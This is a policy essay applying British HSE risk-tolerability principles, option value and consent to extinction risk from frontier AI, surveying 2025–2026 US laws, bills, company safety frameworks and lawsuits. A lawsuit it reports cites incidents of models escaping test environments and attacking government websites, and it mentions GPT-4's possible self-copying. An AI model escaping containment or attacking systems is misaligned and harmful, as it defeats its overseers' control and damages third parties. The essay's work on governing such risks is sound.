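British regulators expect to correct their mistakes. In 1993 HSE studied the crowds at Pinner Fair, a street fair in north-west London that drew about 50,000 people a year. The organisers changed the layout and procedures, and HSE found significant improvements when it returned in 1994. HSE treats this kind of follow-up as the last stage of every decision, but after an extinction nobody would be left to carry it out.

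Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), explained why irreversibility matters even to someone who is not risk-averse. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits misses what economists call option value, the value of waiting when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming.

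Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new AI system. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe and brings benefits of 100, and a 10% chance that it causes permanent harm of 800. The expected result of allowing it now is:

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 800) = 10.

The expected result of going ahead is positive, so a simple comparison favours it. Suppose that a delay would lose 20 of the benefit but reveal whether the system is safe. The government could then allow the system only if it was safe, with an expected result of 0.9 × 80 = 72, so waiting is much better. If the government could instead withdraw a harmful system after losing only 50, going ahead at once would be worth 90 − 5 = 85, which is better than waiting.

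The advantage of waiting depends on learning something. If the government learned nothing during the delay, it would face the same gamble later with a smaller benefit, and it would do better to go ahead now or not at all. Option value therefore supports pausing AI development if researchers can use the time to find better tests or ways of controlling models, but much less so if they can learn what matters only by building the more dangerous system.

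The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned these ideas into rules for government in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). For irreversible harms, he argued that regulators should pay a premium to keep their options open, as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. For catastrophic harms, he recommended giving special attention to the worst outcomes, even unlikely ones, and buying a margin of safety as insurance.

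In both cases Sunstein wanted regulators to consider the losses a precaution would cause, because those can also be irreversible. Money spent on a power station that nobody needs is gone, and a patient who dies waiting for a new drug cannot benefit if it is approved later. He also noted that every loss is irreversible in some sense, so the word needs a narrower meaning before it can justify special treatment. Human extinction is irreversible under almost any definition. The loss of a year of economic growth may be permanent too, but people can make up for it in other ways.

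### Future generations

Extinction would also keep everyone who might have lived later from being born. If humanity survived for another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion more people would live. If each of them counted equally, extinction would be 12,500 times worse than the deaths of people alive today.

Official appraisals would give future people much less weight, because they discount benefits more the later they arrive. HSE's 2001 rules set the discount rate at 6% a year but also raised the value of future safety by 4% a year, because people pay more for safety as incomes rise, leaving a net rate of about 2%. At that rate, with about 130 million births a year, all future people would count as about 6.5 billion deaths today. Including them would make extinction 1.8 times as bad as counting only people alive today, instead of 12,500 times. Whether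 to discount therefore matters far more than whether the disproportion factor is 2 or 10.

In 1992, HSE called discounting questionable for effects on people not yet born, since there was a case for valuing them no less than the present generation. Nuclear policy had already rejected discounting for future health effects and required the industry to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today. In 2001, HSE wrote that the assumptions behind discounting might need re-examining when costs and benefits lie far in the future.

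The UK government's standard 3.5% discount rate raises a further problem, because it includes an allowance for catastrophic risk, and a precaution against extinction would reduce part of that risk. According to the government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the rate consists of 0.5% for impatience, 2% for expected growth in consumption and 1% for the chance that some upheaval will wipe out a project's benefits, which covers much more than extinction. If the whole 1% were a constant yearly chance of extinction, humanity would last another 100 years on average, and halving that chance would double the average to 200. An appraisal that kept the rate fixed would miss this benefit.

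The calculations for people alive today are enough to justify strong precautions, so the value of future generations doesn't have to be settled first. That value matters more when a precaution is very expensive or when the catastrophe would leave survivors, since an event that killed 99% of people might still leave most of the future intact.

### The case for weighing costs

Several writers have defended weighing costs against extinction. Their calculations use finite values, and most of them conclude that governments spend too little.

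In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put the cost of extinction at a deliberately low $600 trillion, about $100,000 for each person then alive. Even so, when he assumed a 1 in 10 million yearly chance that the Brookhaven collider would destroy the Earth, the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to cast doubt on whether the experiment was worthwhile.

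Posner also suggested that, when nobody knows the probability, officials can work backwards from a budget to the risk reduction it implies. If a government spends $6 million a year to prevent a $600 trillion loss, it is acting as though the spending cuts the yearly risk by about 1 in 100 million. Officials can then ask whether they believe the true reduction is so small, though the calculation does not estimate it.

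Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made a similar argument with standard American figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They estimated that a package of measures against dangers including pandemics, nuclear war and AI would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed all 330 million Americans, the package would prevent 330,000 expected American deaths. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.3 trillion, more than eight times the cost. Allowing for survivors and for discounting lowers the benefit, but Shulman and Thornley still found that the package easily passes an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only Americans alive today. The weakest number is the 0.1-point risk reduction, which rests on judgement.

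The economist Charles Jones reached a comparable result in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculated that the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per death prevented, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of output a year.

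This assumes the money removes the whole risk. Jones therefore added a model in which spending is only partly effective, and varied the size of the risk and the effect of the money. Most versions supported spending at least 1% of output a year, even with no weight on future generations. If money could not reduce the risk at all, the right amount to spend would be zero, so the result depends on whether useful safety work exists to fund.

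Together these calculations show that weighing costs against extinction need not be meaningless or complacent. They are more useful for showing that present spending is too low than for setting a limit on it, because nobody has measured how much risk a given sum removes.

### The benefits of AI

A precaution that delays or prevents a useful technology deprives people of its benefits, as well as reducing the developer's profits. HSE recognised this for electricity, which exposes people to a yearly risk of death of about 1 in a million but saves many more lives by providing heat, light and power for medical equipment. An analysis that counted only the electrocutions would support banning electricity.

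About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would postpone medical advances that could have prevented 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. Counting every death equally and ignoring future generations, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. If AI could have prevented 10% of deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,400. Both thresholds are low compared with many experts' estimates of the total risk, but a year's delay might remove only a small part of that risk.

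In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In one example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best policy is to use AI for about 40 years. By then, there would be about a one in three chance that humanity had died out, and consumption would be about 55 times higher if it had survived.

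If extra income loses its value faster than that, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, no amount of wealth can compensate for a large chance of death, and the acceptable risk falls sharply, to a few per cent. It rises again, to roughly a quarter, if AI also greatly extends people's lives, because longer life is the same kind of benefit as the one people are risking.

Leaving AI's benefits out of the comparison would bias it against AI. But Jones's model shows that when the benefits are included and there is no upper limit on risk, a one in three chance of extinction can count as acceptable because of an assumption about how much people enjoy being richer. HSE put a fixed limit above its utility-based criterion because of a much less extreme form of this problem.

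The British rules treat companies and the government differently when counting such benefits. In HSE's example, a rail company that raises its fares need not consider whether passengers will switch to cars, which are more dangerous, but the government may properly do so. When HSE itself compares options, it considers whether reducing one risk would increase another. For example, banning one solvent might lead factories to use a more hazardous one. On this model, a developer could not excuse a missing precaution by pointing to future cures, but a government deciding whether to stop the whole industry should count them.

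### Would a ban fit the British framework?

If no calculation can be trusted, a government might forbid AI systems that could kill everyone. Both of HSE's main documents allow for such a ban. The first of the three tests in the 1992 text is whether a risk is so great, "or the outcome so unacceptable", that society must refuse it altogether. The 2001 text refers to hazards whose consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", for anyone to be exposed to them. HSE placed activities in the unacceptable region, at the top of its framework, according to societal concerns as well as individual risk. A ban based on severity therefore belongs in that region, where benefits do not normally count.

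HSE gave two grounds for treating an activity this way. The first is that the risk is so high and so hard to control that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work. The second is that society, through democratic processes, judges the controls inadequate, even if experts consider them adequate. Either ground could apply to an AI system that its developers did not know how to control.

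In practice HSE's bans have been rare and much more modest. One covered 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and easily turns into vapour, which makes exposure hard to control. Another covered pottery glazes containing raw lead, and a third kept people under 18 out of certain jobs in lead smelting and battery-making. The substances' dangers were well known, and HSE defended the first two bans partly by arguing that good alternatives existed, so controlling the risk was not worth the effort.

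HSE did not ban nuclear power, although its 1992 document listed a United Nations estimate of 30,000 long-term deaths from Chernobyl. It wrote that the industry must spend very large sums if necessary to make such accidents very unlikely. It expected that stricter rules could usually meet even strong public concern, with licensing as the last step. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the recorded risk of death was low. Banning some AI systems because of severity alone would therefore follow HSE's written principles but go further than HSE has gone in applying them.

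The texts are also inconsistent about whether benefits could justify an activity that would otherwise be banned. Despite the rule for the top region, HSE wrote elsewhere in its 2001 document that regulators should consider a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risks, which implies that someone has weighed the two. There was no tested method for doing this with losses on this scale. HSE noted in 1992 that nobody had fully tested whether surveys could put a price on very major, irreversible environmental losses.

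#### Precaution

The UK government's principles for managing risks to the public commit it to precaution when it has sound reasons to fear irreversible harm but cannot assess the risk with confidence. But they also require action to be proportionate, and decisions to be revisited as knowledge changes. Another principle makes those who impose a risk responsible for the consequences of failing to control it. That gives a chemical company a strong reason to be careful, but if a company caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold it responsible.

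Precaution in this sense still takes costs into account, so it does not automatically mean prohibition. The definition HSE quoted, from a 1992 United Nations conference, forbids using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage, so nobody has to prove the danger first.

#### Objections to bans based on severity

A rule that ignored probability would forbid far too much. Read literally, "however small the likelihood" would have ruled out the Brookhaven collider even at its corrected risk of less than 1 in a trillion a year. HSE's requirement of good reason to believe that serious harm might occur prevents the most extreme prohibitions, but it makes the rule depend on likelihood again, at least as a minimum level of plausibility.

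Bans can also cause the kind of harm they aim to prevent. If advanced AI would help to stop an engineered pandemic, forbidding it might increase the total chance of extinction. Sunstein criticizes strong precautionary rules in general because they forbid every option when each carries some danger of catastrophe, and so give no guidance. A ban on AI avoids this problem only if somebody compares the risk it removes with the risks it leaves or creates, which again involves weighing.

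Deciding what to ban is difficult too, because severity depends on what a system could do and where people use it. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but dangerous with access to a biology laboratory. A ban could also come too late. HSE pointed out that banning asbestos was an incomplete solution because so many buildings already contained it. Similarly, people would keep copies of an open-weight model after a ban.

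The most defensible kind of ban is conditional, like exclusion under HSE's framework, and so avoids some of these problems. A government could forbid a class of AI systems if there was a credible account of how they might kill everyone, state what evidence of control would end the ban, and review it at fixed dates. This would preserve the value of waiting without requiring a price for extinction. But some of AI's benefits would be lost while the ban lasted, and it would become permanent if no developer could ever produce the evidence.

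## Who may decide that everyone should bear the risk?

Somebody needs the authority to decide for everyone exposed, whether a government bans a class of AI systems or limits their risk. HSE defines a risk as tolerable only while people are willing to live with it and trust that it is being controlled. The objection is that AI companies have not asked for the public's agreement or earned its confidence.

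### Consent in the British framework

In 1992 HSE wrote that judgements about tolerability are "not matters for experts alone". It said they belong to the people who have to bear the risks, who are entitled to the best possible technical advice. But the neighbours of a proposed dam cannot each decide whether to build it. They would bear the danger while people further away shared the benefits. Some decisions also shift risk on to a later generation. HSE thought a country could settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes, as it does other conflicts over large benefits and costs.

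Consent under HSE's 2001 definition of "tolerable" is collective, so one objector cannot veto a power station. There is also a practical reason to consult people. HSE's research report *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* concluded that attempts to manage risk are unlikely to succeed if they exclude significant stakeholders or ignore the rewards of taking risks.

HSE also expected society to be stricter about a risk when it has a choice. London cannot avoid its tidal river, and the specification for the Thames Barrier allowed a yearly chance of just under 1 in 1,000 that a freak tide would overtop it. HSE wrote that society might reasonably demand a lower chance of disaster from nuclear power, because it has some choice about whether to accept that risk. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, at least for a government that can stop its own companies from developing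 it.

### Häggström's taxi

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and the driver asks the passengers for permission. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman had asked permission from few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

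Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. He also accepts that some risks do not need permission. He would not object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He believes the current risk is at least 10%, which many experts would dispute. His argument for consent depends less on that figure, because he expects AI to transform work and society even if it goes well.

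Medicine's rule of informed consent is hard to apply to AI risk. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, but if every person on Earth could refuse a new AI model, a single refusal would stop it. Such a veto would also have halted much of the technological progress that made societies rich. But people who have no right to refuse have not given informed consent in the medical sense. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but in 2025 he saw nothing like this happening.

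That has changed a little in the United States. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats, who had won back control of Congress, were stressing the need to regulate AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026). But the elections were not about how much risk of extinction to accept.

Consenting to the risk from one AI model would not mean consenting to the risk from the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

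### Who can refuse permission?

British nuclear inspectors could refuse a licence or direct a company to take any action they considered necessary. In HSE's account, a company had to meet the basic safety standards even if doing so put it out of business. The commission that oversaw HSE included representatives of employers, employees, local authorities and the public. By law, the commission could not instruct HSE about licensing or enforcement in a particular case, which kept the industry's representatives out of those decisions. But a minister, who was an elected politician, could direct HSE on a specific matter.

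The public could follow much of this process. HSE published the comments it received on its 1988 document, the conclusions of its long-term safety reviews, and quarterly announcements of significant incidents. The inquiries into Sizewell B and Hinkley Point took place before construction, while the government could still refuse permission.

AI companies, by contrast, largely set their own limits and judge whether they have met them. The EU has one of the stronger legal powers to intervene. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer if it does not comply. But the developer does not need approval before releasing the model.

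California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It does not require them to get the state's permission to release a model. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that year, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests models that companies agree to share, but it has no power to block their release.

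#### The American system

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day review in which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

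By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. A secret licensing system may restrain companies, but the public cannot find out how much risk the government has accepted on its behalf.

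Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described this as continued self-regulation. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the signatories later agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of December 2026, but the accord remains nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that they had also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may find problems that a company missed, but they are hired by the company they audit, whereas nuclear inspectors did not depend on the operator for their jobs.

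#### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress want to write government control of advanced AI into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

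- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which makes it the most like a nuclear licence.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities.

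The other two bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act's coverage of internal use matters because a dangerous model could cause harm before its release. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies are also trying to shape the legislation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop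 a dangerous release than it is now.

Any of these bills would give public officials clearer authority to refuse. But as Hashim and colleagues describe the bills, Congress would largely leave those officials to decide what chance of catastrophe is too high.

### Have the companies earned confidence?

Tolerating a risk also requires confidence that it is being controlled. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that five leading companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had not earned that confidence. They wrote the essay for MIRI, but it gives only their own views.

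They wanted each company to estimate the total risk it imposes on society and to stop any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. The estimate would have to include the chance that the company fails to foresee, detect or control a dangerous ability. None of the five frameworks included a process for producing such estimates or stated how much remaining risk the company would accept.

The best example from Collman and colleagues is Anthropic's treatment of highly persuasive AI. Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any substantial source of risk, yet it left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not understand the ability well enough. They reply that poor understanding should make the estimate of a risk more uncertain, and does not justify leaving the risk out. In the petroleum industry, they explain, people who investigate accidents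 and near misses look for risks that the company had not documented. Managers must then formally accept those risks or plan to reduce them.

They also criticise companies for treating test results as facts about a model. For example, Google DeepMind described its safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", though it could only know which models it had assessed as posing such risks. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not prove that the model lacks it.

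Some of this evidence is out of date, because the essay covers OpenAI's framework of December 2023 and Anthropic's of March 2025, and both companies have since revised them. Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with current knowledge, which many readers will doubt. But their main request is reasonable even if they are wrong about that. A company that considers its risk acceptably low can publish an estimate for others to criticise. The estimate would be too weak to prove a model safe, but people would learn from it how much risk the company believes it is asking them to bear.

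Company leaders already give numerical estimates of AI risk in public. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, Broadband Breakfast reported. That estimate covers the whole future of AI, so it does not show how much of the risk he attributes to Anthropic.

Häggström gives two examples of people going ahead despite acknowledged doubts. Physicists on the Manhattan Project thought a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but their report called further work on the question "highly desirable". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but also called for more research. Neither the bomb test nor the model's release caused a catastrophe, but in both cases the people in charge had decided for everyone else that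 the remaining doubt was small enough.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their case relies on California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also allege that they have had to divert resources from other work to address the danger.

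Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders and incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products "as inevitable" or to regulate itself when its products are this dangerous.

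State governments have made narrower requests. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

A court, like a public inquiry, can make companies answer criticism and produce evidence. But a judge in San Francisco would apply a law about business practices to a dispute between particular parties. Patients who hope AI will find a cure for their illness, and people in other countries, might have no one to speak for them. A British inquiry into a power station could consider the need for electricity as well as the danger, and it left the decision to ministers. Although the lawsuit is evidence that people want a say in the decision,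 it is not a good way to give everyone one.

### How much risk would the public accept?

HSE inferred what workers would tolerate from the risks they already ran for pay. Nobody can infer the public's tolerance for the risk of a global AI catastrophe this way, because people cannot choose to avoid it, so somebody has to ask them.

A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that American voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, as Hashim and colleagues report. This suggests that voters are uneasy about the pace of development, but it does not show how much risk they would accept. A person who wants AI to slow down might accept a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, or none.

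Even if everyone stated the highest yearly risk they would accept, a government would need a rule for combining the answers. Suppose five people answer zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1% and 2%. If each has a veto, the limit is zero. If the majority decides, it is 1 in 10,000, because three would accept that much and only two would accept more. If the fifth person runs the AI company and decides alone, it is 2%.

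### Did anyone vote for the British limits?

Defenders of the framework can point out that HSE's limits never went to a popular vote either. HSE even overruled Barnes's proposal from the Hinkley Point inquiry to limit the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE decided that this would work better as a check for managers, because the average depends on which workers the company counts.

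This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a limit needs a referendum, but it does not justify letting AI companies set their own limits. HSE did not profit from a looser limit, published its reasons, and worked under a law that Parliament could change. An AI company may earn more if its limit is loose, and the public cannot vote out its directors.

Representative governments often delegate technical decisions, and they have to, given the problems with individual vetoes. Congress could give a regulator authority over AI models, much as Parliament did for nuclear reactors. But about 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States, and these people would be exposed to an American model without having a vote for the Congress that allowed it.

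HSE faced a small version of this problem with French reactors that could affect southern England. It described their risk as one that "exists and is accepted", although British voters had no say in French licensing. Those voters had some indirect protection because the French government had to consider its own citizens, many of whom lived much closer to the reactors.

The same reasoning applies to AI and extinction, since a regulator that saved Americans would save everyone else too. But the regulator may weigh the benefits differently than other countries would. If American companies take most of the profits, or the American military gains an advantage, the US government may accept a chance of extinction that other countries would refuse.

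### Would shared benefits make the risk fair?

AI's benefits may also cross borders. A new medicine could help people in every country, so the people who bear the risk might also share the benefits. That would be fairer than a dam that endangers one village to supply a distant city.

But people who would benefit from AI may still be unwilling to run the risk. To speed up medical research, a dying patient might accept a risk that a healthy parent would refuse, and a shareholder may gain much more than a worker whose job disappears. Governments could share the gains through taxes and access to medicines. Until they do, the prospect of wide benefits is only a reason to ask people to accept the risk, which they could still refuse.

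### What if other developers continue?

Developers who defend judging models by marginal risk argue that restraint by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. That matters to whether stopping would work, but it does not give the company authority to proceed. Häggström's taxi driver would still need the passengers' permission to jump the bridge, even if another driver were ready to take them.

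Companies also face legal risks if they try to slow down together. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two months later, the nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta for refusing to stop. National licensing would end this dilemma, so the argument about rivals is a weak objection to licensing.

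The argument is stronger between countries. Claims Journal reported that the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China. An American licence would not bind Chinese developers, and would reduce the total risk less if they were close behind and kept going. It could reduce the risk substantially if American companies were well ahead or China adopted similar rules. An international agreement could cover the developers that no single country can control, but many of the people exposed to the risk live under governments they did not elect.
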